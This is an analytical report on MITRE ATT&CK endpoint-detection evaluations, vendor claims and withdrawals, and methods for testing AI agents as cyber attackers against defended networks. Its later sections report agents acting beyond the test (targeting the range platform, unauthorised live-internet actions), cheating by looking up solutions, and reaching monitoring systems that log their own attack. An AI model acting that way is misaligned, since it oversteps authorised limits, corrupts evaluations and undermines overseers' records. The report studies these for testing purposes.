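Leaving out the Scattered Spider scenario makes a large difference because most products detected a smaller share of it. By IT-Administrator's count, the median product detected 19 of 28 substeps (68%) in the Mustang Panda scenario but 21 of 62 (34%) in the Scattered Spider scenario. One product detected 23 substeps in the first and none in the second. A company that keeps much of its data in the cloud could choose badly if it relied on the Windows results.

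Claims about false positives also depend on which tests the vendor includes. Cynet advertises "zero detection false positives" and explains that its product ignored all 17 harmless substeps in the detection scenarios. Yet Forrester reports that Cynet's product blocked harmless activity in the protection test that contained no attack. Both can be true because the word "detection" excludes the protection tests, which few buyers are likely to notice.

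Forrester reports the same problem for Cybereason, which is harder to reconcile with that company's publicity. Cybereason claims perfect detection and protection with "no false positives", without limiting the claim to the detection scenarios. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes false positives as "minimal" and "extremely low".

Cybereason also claims "100% SOC efficiency". A SOC (security operations centre) is the team that monitors an organisation's network and reviews alerts. To support the claim, the company says it grouped its alerts under only six cases. That may well save analysts time, but the number of cases has no obvious maximum from which to calculate a percentage. The claim also appears to break MITRE's rule against metrics it has not assessed.

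ESET was more open about its weaker result, publishing its 66.67% detection score beside its 100% protection score. Its chief technology officer, Juraj Malcho, said MITRE had "never been about winners and losers". The tie for first place does little to separate the vendors, because only nine took the protection tests and CrowdStrike, Cybereason, Cynet, Trend Micro and WatchGuard all claimed complete protection too.

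### Whether a perfect result deserves suspicion

Allie Mellen, an analyst at Forrester, wrote after the 2024 round that buyers should not trust vendors' claims of 100%. She thought vendors making these claims were probably picking the results that suited them, using settings too sensitive for a working network, or treating the evaluation as a competition instead of a chance to improve.

Her main technical argument is that an ATT&CK technique is not always a sign of an attack. Opening a command window on a Unix computer counts as a technique, but administrators do it constantly. The catalogue also lists AppleScript, a tool for automating tasks on Apple computers, yet MITRE used it in the test to generate harmless background activity. A product that raised an alert every time it saw a technique would score well on detection but overwhelm the people who had to read the alerts.

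The 2025 results partly answer this objection. Three products achieved near-perfect detection without configuration changes and without false alarms in the detection scenarios, so a product can achieve high coverage without flagging everything. But 17 harmless substeps are too few to establish that a product rarely raises false alarms. Cynet's and Cybereason's products also blocked harmless activity in the separate noise test, as one would expect from very sensitive products if Mellen's argument is right.

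Her other criticisms vary in strength. Selective reporting is easy to demonstrate from the vendors' own footnotes. There is much less public evidence for the charge of unrealistic settings, which resembles Chelmo's "MITRE mode". Treating the evaluation as a competition may distort publicity, but it does not make a result false. A claim of 100% therefore warrants checking the details but does not prove manipulation.

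Vendors can reply that buyers need summaries, because few have time to read thousands of results and a vendor knows its product well enough to explain its results. Forrester accepts that vendors' breakdowns can be useful when they clearly state the data and the product's strengths. Sophos and Trend Micro met part of this standard in 2025 by disclosing that their figures were measured after configuration changes.

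Anyone can check a vendor's claim against the data MITRE publishes. Shen and colleagues checked CrowdStrike's, but their paper appeared in July 2024, more than three years after the advertisement. Former Forrester analyst Josh Zelonis updated his counting script much sooner, so buyers who knew about it could check quickly. For the 2025 round, however, Chelmo found the raw data file inaccessible a month after publication. Open data make misleading claims riskier for vendors, but corrections often come too late for buyers who have already seen the claim.

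### Who ranks the products when MITRE does not

MITRE refuses to rank participants, but others have done so. After the 2022 round, TechSpective criticised vendors for spinning the results and then declared Cybereason's results the best in the programme's history. In 2025, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and Sophos all published charts comparing participants. CrowdStrike's chart used the results after all runs, while Cybereason's used those without configuration changes, so the same competitor could look better in one chart than in the other.

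MITRE's own website can reinforce a favourable impression. According to Cynet, the 2024 results page included configuration changes by default, and visitors had to clear a checkbox to see how products had performed before those changes. Cynet competes with the vendors it criticises, but any visitor could check this claim. A buyer who looked up an advertised 100% might have found it confirmed without realising that the product had needed a second attempt.

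An official ranking would create other problems, because MITRE would have to decide how much weight to give telemetry (a record without an alert), and vendors would tune their products to whatever formula it chose. In the APT3 recount, SentinelOne was second with telemetry included and last without it. MITRE has good reason not to present either order as correct.

MITRE could still set a common format for vendors' claims. It could require any vendor that quoted a percentage to give the number of substeps detected in the initial run, the total across all scenarios, and the false positives from both the detection and protection tests. The vendor could add any explanation it liked. CrowdStrike would then have had to print "64 of 174 substeps with an alert" beside its 100% for the Carbanak and FIN7 round, and WatchGuard to state that its figure covered 28 of 90 substeps.

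MITRE already reviews publicity before it appears, so it could enforce such a format. Its ban on comments about other participants' results is less helpful to buyers. The ban may discourage unfair attacks, but competitors have the knowledge and motive to expose a misleading claim quickly. SentinelOne (2021) published a video that October comparing its Carbanak and FIN7 results with CrowdStrike's. The video was advertising, but the difference in visibility it promoted was real. Under the 2025 rules, a vendor could not publish a similar comparison, even if every figure were accurate.

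## Why vendors withdrew, and whether voluntary testing can last

MITRE's publicity rules apply only to vendors that enter the Evaluations, and the number entering the enterprise round fell from 30 in 2023 to 11 in 2025.

### How many vendors took part

Before the decline, MITRE's announcements named 30 vendors in both the 2022 Wizard Spider and Sandworm round (MITRE, 2022) and the 2023 Turla round. Techzine Global also gives 30 for 2022, but press counts for 2023 vary. Techzine Global gives 29, Poireault gives 30, and IT-Administrator writes that 31 vendors signed up.

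The figure of 31 probably includes Cisco. *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation* (2023), from the security-testing standards association AMTSO, lists the same vendors as MITRE plus Cisco. Cisco may have signed up and dropped out before publication. The figure of 29 also appears in Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2023 MITRE Engenuity Evaluations* (2024), but it doesn't match MITRE's list.

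| Round | Participants | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018, APT3 | 12 | – |
| 2019, APT29 | 21 | +9 |
| 2020, Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | +8 |
| 2022, Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | +1 |
| 2023, Turla | 30 | 0 |
| 2024, ransomware and North Korea | 19 | −11 |
| 2025, Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 | −8 |

The 2019 figure is the number of products whose results Shen and colleagues counted. MITRE's 2022 announcement gives 12 for that round, probably by mistake, since it also gives 12 for the APT3 round.

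Only nine of the 30 vendors from 2023 took part in 2025, along with two others, Acronis and Cyberani. Mergers explain a little of the decline. For example, MITRE's 2023 list has separate entries for Broadcom and VMware, but Broadcom now owns VMware's Carbon Black product.

The largest drop in participation came in 2024, a year before the best-known withdrawals, and CrowdStrike was among the vendors missing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), a Reddit user who claimed to work for the company suggested that the test came too soon after the worldwide outage of 19 July 2024, which affected its EDR product. CrowdStrike returned the following year, so a vendor that skips one round has not necessarily left permanently.

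### What the departing companies said

Microsoft announced on 13 June 2025 that it would not enter that year's round. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that the company wanted to focus all its resources on new products and its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve Microsoft's own security.

SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. SentinelOne (2025) said it would assign its engineers to customer projects and its product plans. Palo Alto Networks said it was refocusing its "engineering and testing resources" to speed up innovation.

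All three vendors praised MITRE, and none openly criticised the test. SentinelOne may have hinted at dissatisfaction when it wrote that "done right, nothing has come close" to the Evaluations and that it hoped MITRE would maintain this standard, but it did not identify any specific problem. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks declined to tell Infosecurity Magazine more, and Microsoft did not respond.

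Their stated reason is plausible, since vendors pay to take part and their engineers may spend months preparing. But companies of this size could presumably have found the staff if they had thought the results worth it. Microsoft had used its result to promote its product as recently as December 2024. Palo Alto Networks withdrew from MITRE's test but stressed that it was still taking part in other independent tests, and AV-Comparatives certified its product again in May 2026.

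### What others think the reasons were

MITRE's Charles Clancy told Infosecurity Magazine that he was in close contact with the three vendors and believed he knew why they had left. He agreed that the test takes a lot of their time and staff, and conceded that his team may have made the 2025 round too hard. He also said MITRE used to hold an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives, but that the forum had "fallen off" over the previous couple of years.

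Clancy's account is second-hand, and he has an interest in making the problems sound easy to fix. Still, two of his three explanations are criticisms of his own programme, which makes them more credible. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks have not publicly confirmed them.

Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine, pointed to two recent additions to the test, alert counts and cloud attacks, as possible reasons vendors withdrew. ManageEngine was developing an EDR product and planned to enter in 2026, so Santharam had reason to study the test, but he was speculating about other companies' motives.

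Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, wrote on LinkedIn that the Evaluations had begun as a great initiative but had become "vendor theater", in which companies spent huge resources on publicity instead of better security. He suspected that some vendors had used budget cuts at MITRE and at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as an opportunity to withdraw. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck called the test a "giant distraction" from building better products.

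Gofman's employer took part in 2025 and advertised its results heavily, so his criticism was not an excuse for staying away. His charge of theatre fits the publicity vendors produced each year. His other criticism, that the test was "overly endpoint-focused", is weaker because the round added attacks on cloud services and login systems.

Techzine Global later cited Infosecurity Magazine as saying that the vendors withdrew because participation felt like a PR stunt. In the Infosecurity article, that criticism comes from Gofman and Garrity, not the vendors. Forrester guesses more cautiously that the companies prioritized their own products, probably because of other investments and market conditions.

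### Why a successful vendor might leave

A vendor with an excellent record may have little to gain from another round. Palo Alto Networks said its product had detected 100% of the attack at technique level in each of the two rounds before 2025. In 2025 the company could at best have repeated that result, and a lower one would have looked like a decline.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Let *p* be the chance of a good result, *G* the benefit of a good result, *L* the harm from a poor one, *A* the harm from being conspicuously absent, and *C* the cost of taking part. Entering pays if:

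*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* + *A* > *C*

Suppose *G* is 10, *L* is 20, *C* is 4 and nobody minds an absence, so *A* is zero. With a 90% chance of a good result, the left side is 9 − 2 = 7, and the vendor enters. If a harder test lowers that chance to 75%, the left side is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, and the vendor stays away.

In this model, one withdrawal could also lead to others. *A* is large when every major competitor takes part, because customers will ask why a vendor is missing. It shrinks once a company as prominent as Microsoft has left. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced their withdrawals three months after Microsoft, which fits this pattern, but they may have decided for unrelated reasons.

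### How withdrawals change the results

When vendors choose whether to enter, the average result depends on who enters as well as on how good the products are. Suppose ten products would detect 95, 90, 85, 80, 75, 60, 50, 45, 40 and 30% of an attack:

| Products in the test | Average | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---:|---:|
| All ten | 65% | 65 points |
| Without the four weakest | 81% | 35 points |
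| Without the three strongest | 54% | 50 points |
| Without either group | 72% | 20 points |

If the four weakest products leave, the average score rises by 16 points even though no product has improved. The remaining scores are also closer together, so buyers learn less from the test about how the products differ.

Techzine Global argues that this happened to MITRE. It gives average detection rates of 75% for 2022 and 73% for 2023, and says that in 2024 two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack. It claims that the weaker vendors left and that the average in 2025 was "almost 100 percent", which it considers too high for a good test.

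MITRE's data for 2025 do not support that last figure, at least by IT-Administrator's strict count, in which three of the 11 products reached 89 or 90 of the 90 substeps but the median was 33 and the lowest result was 10. The highest average compatible with these figures is:

(3 × 90 + 2 × 88 + 5 × 33 + 10) / (11 × 90) ≈ 63%

Including general detections and configuration changes would give a higher average. But ESET reported only 60 of 90 substeps, so not all the vendors' own figures were close to 100%. Techzine Global names only CrowdStrike and Sophos as having full coverage, and may have generalised from the results that vendors chose to advertise.

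Weak performance doesn't fully explain the withdrawals either. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had all advertised excellent results in earlier rounds before withdrawing, while some products with low detection rates stayed in the test. The 2025 round still separated strong products from weak ones, but the top three were at most one substep apart.

Someone could measure how much the change of participants affected the average by comparing the results of the nine vendors that took part in both 2023 and 2025. The companies would then be the same in both years, although the attacks and categories would still differ.

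The missing products may matter more to buyers than a distorted average. According to IT-Administrator, all three vendors that withdrew are among the leaders in the current market report by the research firm Gartner. A company choosing between Microsoft's product and CrowdStrike's cannot use the 2025 results to compare them.

In principle, buyers could bring vendors back by treating absence as a sign of weakness. Vendors with decent products would then take part to avoid suspicion, and those still missing would look worse. This pressure is weak if a vendor can point to good results in other tests. IT-Administrator advises buyers to ask for any independent test from the past three years, because requiring participation in MITRE's would exclude much of the market. This advice is sensible for a single purchase, but it also lets vendors choose the test that suits them best.

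Testers can attract vendors by hiding poor results, which lowers *L* in the model. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products earned the highest certification in a test of how well they prevent and respond to attacks. AV-Comparatives does not name the other three, and it also leaves failures off the list for its detection test.

### How MITRE tried to win vendors back

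Clancy said in September 2025 that MITRE was working to bring back the vendor forum for the 2026 round. Trifiletti describes plans for forums and advisory councils in which outsiders could help shape the exercise, its objectives and its metrics, but plays down the decline, writing that participation varies with "the natural tempo of the program". The number of participants fell from 30 to 11 in two years, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

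On 25 February 2026, MITRE (2026) announced an advisory council for the ATT&CK program. Its 12 members include employees of Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Google, a bank, a hospital company and a university. The council advises on methodology, quality standards and the program's long-term future, but has no decision-making power.

MITRE's announcement of the council concerns ATT&CK as a whole and does not mention the Evaluations, so the council is less clearly a response to the loss of participants than IT-Administrator suggests. A Microsoft employee's seat on the council shows that the company still works with MITRE on the catalogue, but not that it will return to the test.

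MITRE also promised changes to the test itself. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) lists a session advertising the Enterprise 2026 round with "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". The programme has always refused to give scores, so a scoring framework would be a notable change. "No vendor-controlled results" might mean that MITRE will stop counting detections made after configuration changes, or that vendors will have less say in the review.

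Either change would answer some of the criticism but could make the test less attractive to vendors. A company that left because the test was too hard or too expensive has little reason to return to a test in which it can no longer correct mistakes. MITRE therefore has to persuade vendors that buyers will value a stricter result more.

### PIVOT as a competitor

Some of the same vendors have meanwhile joined PIVOT (Precise Insight and Visibility of Tactics), a new test by the British testing company SE Labs. Like MITRE, SE Labs imitates known hacking groups and follows each attack from beginning to end. It also assesses whether a product gives defenders enough information to investigate afterwards.

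SE Labs first ran a private pilot and says the participants included Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro. It announced the public round on 15 September 2026 and named Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos as participants. Testing began in July and was due to end in October, with results expected in January 2027.

PIVOT differs from MITRE's earlier enterprise rounds in several ways:

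| | MITRE's enterprise rounds up to 2025 | PIVOT |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor settings | Vendors prepare for a named adversary | Settings should match a typical customer's |
| Timing | Vendors know when the attack takes place | Vendors know only when the test period starts and ends |
| Ranking | None | SE Labs will publish one |
| Outside check | Anyone can study the published results | Gartner and Forrester examine the evidence before publication |

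The rule on settings addresses the suspicion that vendors enter special versions of their products, but SE Labs still has to judge what counts as typical. Analysts' verification could catch errors and misleading conclusions before they reach buyers, but it cannot fully replace public data, because outsiders would have to trust Gartner and Forrester as well as SE Labs. How much outsiders can check themselves will depend on how detailed the published results are.

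Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (2026) links PIVOT to the withdrawals from MITRE's test. But PIVOT is voluntary too, and SE Labs at first admitted vendors only by invitation. Participants in the private pilot could also see their results before deciding whether to enter the public round. If vendors with poor results stay out, the published average will be too favourable. Cisco and Trend Micro are not among the five vendors named for the public round, but the list may be incomplete, and nothing suggests that they did badly.

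PIVOT has attracted CrowdStrike and Sophos, which also took part in MITRE's 2025 round, and Palo Alto Networks, which did not. Their participation suggests that large vendors still see value in a public test, but they may not stay once SE Labs publishes results that rank them against each other.

### When AI developers have to agree to be tested

Simon Edwards, the head of SE Labs, cites attacks by autonomous AI agents as one reason companies need rigorous tests of their defences. Outsiders who want to test the agents themselves mostly need the consent of the model developers.

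Anyone can pay to use a released model, but it may refuse to take part in an intrusion. The test would then measure its safeguards more than its abilities. To measure its abilities, testers need a version with the safeguards turned off, which normally only the developer can provide. They also depend on the developer for access before release, when the results could still affect whether and how the model is released.

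A missing participant can distort the results of AI intrusion testing more than those of a product test. Suppose agents from five developers complete 20, 25, 30, 35 and 80% of an attack. If the last developer withdraws, the average falls from 38% to 27.5%, and the highest result falls from 80% to 35%. A company that wants to know whether its defences would hold needs the highest result, because an intruder will use the most capable agent available.

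Customers may also put less pressure on AI developers than on security vendors. A company that buys an EDR product suffers if the product fails, so it has a reason to ask for test results. If someone uses an AI agent to break into a network, the victim may not be the developer's customer.

Two developers have promised outsiders more access. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to let evaluators from independent organisations work inside them. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed itself to this step and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. These embedded evaluators could see models and records that an outside tester would have to request. But the pledges are voluntary, so testing would still depend on the developers' consent. Microsoft left MITRE's test with a two-paragraph statement, and an AI developer could end its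 arrangement as easily unless a contract or law prevented it.

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, is a mandatory alternative. When the law requires an audit, a developer cannot avoid it by saying that its engineers are needed elsewhere. But an auditor may check only whether the company followed its own safety procedures, without running an agent against a network. To provide what MITRE's participants once provided voluntarily, a mandatory audit would have to include an intrusion test, give the auditor access to the model without its safeguards, and make enough of the results public for others to check them.

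## Scripted attacks compared with AI agents that choose their own steps

In a MITRE round, the testers know every action before the attack begins. An AI agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so testers don't know the full attack until the run is over. MITRE's coverage figures lose much of their meaning without a fixed list of substeps.

### What changes when the attacker picks its own path

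Without a script, detection rates have no common denominator. In MITRE's 2025 round, 60 detections out of 90 substeps meant the same share of the same attack for any vendor that entered the whole test. With AI agents, one may take 40 actions and another 400 to pursue the same goal, and the count also depends on what the testers call an action. If an agent checks 20 computers with a single command, they could count one action or 20. MITRE decides what to count when it writes the script. Testers of AI agents need to set a counting rule before the first run, or they could choose whichever count gives the result they prefer.

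The same agent also behaves differently from run to run. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, and a small early difference can change the steps the agent takes later. Testers therefore need several runs, each starting from the same state. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes one AI model building on what a different model had already done to a target, which saved it time and money. If testers do not reset the network, they may attribute the first agent's work or alerts to the second.

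Failed attempts can also distort the detection rate. MITRE's red team rehearses its procedure, so most actions succeed the first time, but an AI agent has to find out what works. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026), AI agents attacked networks that other AI agents defended, and in one run the defender detected 6,192 attempts to guess a login. If the attacker had also taken 100 other actions and the defender had missed them all, the detection rate per action would still have been 98% (6,192 of 6,292). MITRE would probably have counted the guessing as one substep or a few.

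The agent can also respond to a block by looking for another way in, unlike MITRE's red team, so the block may delay it by only a few minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put a defender on one of two similar web servers in a small network. The attacker went through the other server and still captured four of the six flags, the hidden markers that prove an intruder has reached a machine. A blocking rate for the defended server would not have counted this intrusion.

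Some agents also act outside the test environment. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that blocked agents began to target the platform that ran the cyber range and the defender's machine, until the researchers explicitly forbade it. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran one cyber challenge 122 times and found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across ten of those runs. Such actions can do harm, and they also spoil the measurement, because an EDR product inside the range records little of what happens on machines outside it.

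Testers also have to check that the agent's progress is genuine. In another experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an agent captured 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers accepted only 14 because it had looked up published solutions. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scripted attacks avoid these problems because the red team has nothing to gain from a shortcut.

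### Why an alert rate says little about stealth

The simplest score for stealth is the number of alerts divided by the number of actions. Suppose Agent A sets off two alerts in 20 actions, while Agent B sets off two in five actions before the defence stops it. Their alert rates are 10% and 40%, so Agent A looks four times as stealthy.

But Agent A's two alerts may also have come in its first five actions, in which case the agents' records would have been identical at that point. Agent A's rate would have fallen afterwards only because nobody stopped it and it took more actions without triggering alerts. The difference between 10% and 40% would then reflect the defenders' response, not either agent's stealth.

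Comparing the agents after five actions each is better but not enough, because one may have spent its five actions listing files while the other had already reached a second computer. A fair comparison needs to look at both agents at the same stage of the attack, such as when each first controls a particular server.

Agents that need fewer actions also have an advantage that the alert rate hides. Let *q* be the chance that an action sets off an alert and *m* the number of actions an agent needs to reach a certain point. If alerts are independent of one another:

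Chance of getting there without an alert = (1 − *q*)ᵐ

An agent that needs 40 actions to reach its goal, each with a 2% chance of triggering an alert, will trigger none about 45% of the time. An agent that needs only eight actions, each with a 5% chance, will trigger none about 66% of the time, so it is harder to catch despite its higher alert rate per action. These estimates are rough because they assume alerts are independent. Real alerts tend to cluster, since an agent may repeat an action that the product recognises.

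### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known cyber range deals with the problem of measuring progress by designing the network around a set attack route. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company with about 20 computers in four subnets (separate sections of the network). According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without any login details and has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move through the network to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

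The attack has 32 steps, which the testers group into nine milestones. Each step is a point on a route that AISI's experts laid out by arranging the weaknesses in sequence. The agent chooses how to get from one point to the next, and may need one command or many. A MITRE substep, by contrast, is an action that the red team carries out. AISI's 32 steps therefore measure how far an agent has got, but would be a poor denominator for an alert rate.

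*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting and has access to common security-testing tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When the record of a run grows too long, the software condenses it so the model can continue.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later checkpoint, a newer saved version of the same model, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI does not give confidence intervals for these counts, but anyone can calculate them. The exact 95% interval covers the true success rates that are reasonably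 compatible with a result:

| Model | Runs finished | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If the versions were equally good, their nine completed runs out of 20 would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time by chance. The later checkpoint also finished three of ten runs on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, and this strengthens the case for a real improvement.

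More runs would narrow the intervals, to about 50–70% for 60 successes in 100 runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500, plus the cost of the network. A national institute could afford that. MITRE's human operators needed three days per product in the APT29 round, so they could hardly have repeated an attack 100 times.

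The average number of steps uses more of the information in each run. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Three of the Mythos runs reached step 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. The overall average combines complete successes with runs that ended a little past the halfway point, and few runs may have stopped near step 22. AISI also cautions that the number of steps does not show why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

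An agent's progress also depends on its token budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expects it would get further with more. In a test of stealth, a larger budget gives the agent more chances to reach its goal and to set off an alert, so two agents with different budgets are hard to compare on either measure.

None of these results show whether a defender would have noticed the agents. AISI says its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools common on real networks, and that models face no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. It therefore can't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In its May report, AISI describes the ranges as small, undefended company networks where the attacker already has access.

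Installing an EDR product and counting the alerts would solve only part of this problem. An agent that loses nothing by triggering alerts has no reason to avoid them, so the count would be a poor measure of how stealthy it could be. Testers would have to tell the agent that detection will end its run or count against it, and ideally compare the results with runs without that instruction.

In April, AISI announced that it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response, but its ranges still lacked them in July. None of the titles of its posts up to 25 November 2026 mention a defended range, although Zorz reported that AISI had tested models on a hardened range. Hardening removes weaknesses from a network but does not provide anyone to notice an intruder and respond.

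### MITRE's own tests of AI attackers

MITRE has also studied the attacker's side, in a project separate from the ATT&CK Evaluations. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that security experts can use to build repeatable tests of what a language model could contribute to a cyberattack. In SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*, the researchers explain that cyberattacks have often required highly educated operators, teams from several disciplines and a sponsor with ample resources. A model that replaced some of these would allow more groups to attack.

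Dotter says in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that most existing tests were one-off or covered specific tasks, such as capture-the-flag competitions, in which participants solve security puzzles. Kouremetis and colleagues wanted to avoid pass-or-fail tests and relate a model's performance to realistic attacks.

They tested the framework with three benchmarks. One consists of multiple-choice questions about attackers' methods, and DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of them correctly. This is evidence of knowledge, but a model may not be able to apply that knowledge on a network. In other tests, models acted as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of attack and defence, where the Llama and Mixtral families improved markedly on earlier models. All of these models are old now, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

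A simulation suits an attacker that behaves differently every time, because testers can easily restart the simulation and always know its exact state. But its alerts depend on how its makers modelled the defence. Testers can compare how conspicuous different agents' actions are under those assumptions. To learn whether a particular EDR product would catch an agent, they still have to run the product.

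### AI agents against working defences

Sperisen and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that useful tests will probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The examples published so far support both warnings.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of AI agents on a copy of AISI's own research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same detection systems as the live platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that researchers should not be able to read. One model found a way to do this by combining five separate steps, at a cost of less than £150 in tokens.

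A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced monitoring system, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on the machines, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour as anomalous, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other access rights. A tester with only the basic system would have concluded that the agents went undetected. The case is good evidence that detection results depend heavily on the monitoring system used, though AISI doesn't give the number of actions or alerts, so readers can't calculate a detection rate.

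Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues provide more figures. They used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and gave it an hour on each of two simpler networks, first without a defender and then with AI defenders in different positions:

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
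| One agent in control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

On the larger network, the defenders achieved the zeros by making every server unreachable, so the company's own staff could not have used the servers either. MITRE's noise test was designed to expose this kind of defence. If an AI intrusion test includes no harmless activity on the network, evaluators can mistake a shutdown for protection.

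The researchers' measure of defensive success is also too generous. It counts every flag the attacker didn't capture, so a defender gets 33% when the attacker takes 20 of 30, the same number it took without any defender. In one case the attacker captured 21 flags from a defended network, one more than from the undefended one, probably because of ordinary variation between runs.

For a more realistic test, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used two networks from a company that runs military and commercial exercises. The defenders had Wazuh, an open-source system that collects security data and raises alerts, and Velociraptor, a tool for investigating endpoints. They knew the network and had a 30-minute head start. Either Claude Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini, ran the defence:

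| Network | Defender | Duration | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None, all sessions | About 48 h | 16, including some beyond the original 15 |
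| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the Opus defender cut machine losses on the company network by 45%, from 11 to six, and tripled the time the attacker needed. But the first undefended session also ended with six machines lost, after some of the workstations had crashed. On the second network, they compare the defended runs with an attack that took about 48 hours over several sessions. In the first of those sessions, about as long as the shorter defended run, the undefended network lost only three machines. The defenders may well have helped, but with one run per defended condition, the study cannot show how much.

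Detecting the attacker did not guarantee that the defenders stopped it. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 after about two hours, but alias2-mini lost more machines. It left important passwords unchanged and later locked itself out of its own machine. On the second network, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker kept trying for another six hours without success. When alias2-mini defended the same network, it also lost nothing, but mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The model directed much of its effort at the wrong part of the network.

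Ranking these defenders by time to detection would therefore give a different order from ranking them by the number of machines lost. The attacker on the company network also gained access to the monitoring system, which the Opus defender had not properly secured. An agent with that access might be able to read or alter the records of its own attack, so testers need a second record that the agent can't reach.

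All the authors work for the cybersecurity company Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two exercise networks, and both firms stand to benefit if such tests become common. The authors do report results unfavourable to alias2-mini, including its complete failure as an attacker on the simpler networks.

Other researchers have varied the defender instead. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes an AI defence system tested on two live ranges against seven attack sequences from documented intrusions. This resembles MITRE's approach, with an AI system in place of a vendor's product. The results also depended heavily on the AI defender's design. When a language model had to read all the raw security data, only 3.8% of its findings were correct, and even the fastest model would have needed to work 3.7 times faster to keep up. Testers who rely on an AI defender for measurements need to know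 how often it raises false alarms as well as what it detects.

Many tests of AI attackers still don't measure detection. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) examines AI agents as a cheaper alternative to human red teams but leaves the agents' detectability to future work. The agents' traces included several kinds of behaviour that EDR products commonly look for, such as attempts to read passwords from memory. Such behaviour is likely to trigger alerts, but in MITRE's results, products recorded many actions without raising an alert.

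### Picus's two blocking rates

In Picus's figures from 2026, defences blocked 69% of its simulated actions overall, but only 37% of what an autonomous testing tool did after it had entered the network. If the two figures are directly comparable, an attacker that chooses its own steps is about twice as likely as a scripted one to get an action past the defences.

The two figures cover different tasks, however. The simulated attacks include attempts to get in, for example with malicious files that many products recognise, while the autonomous tool was already inside and could do things that resemble an administrator's work. Suppose a defence blocks 85% of attempts to get in and 37% of later actions, whoever carries them out. If two-thirds of the simulated actions are attempts to get in, the overall rate is:

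(2/3 × 85%) + (1/3 × 37%) ≈ 69%

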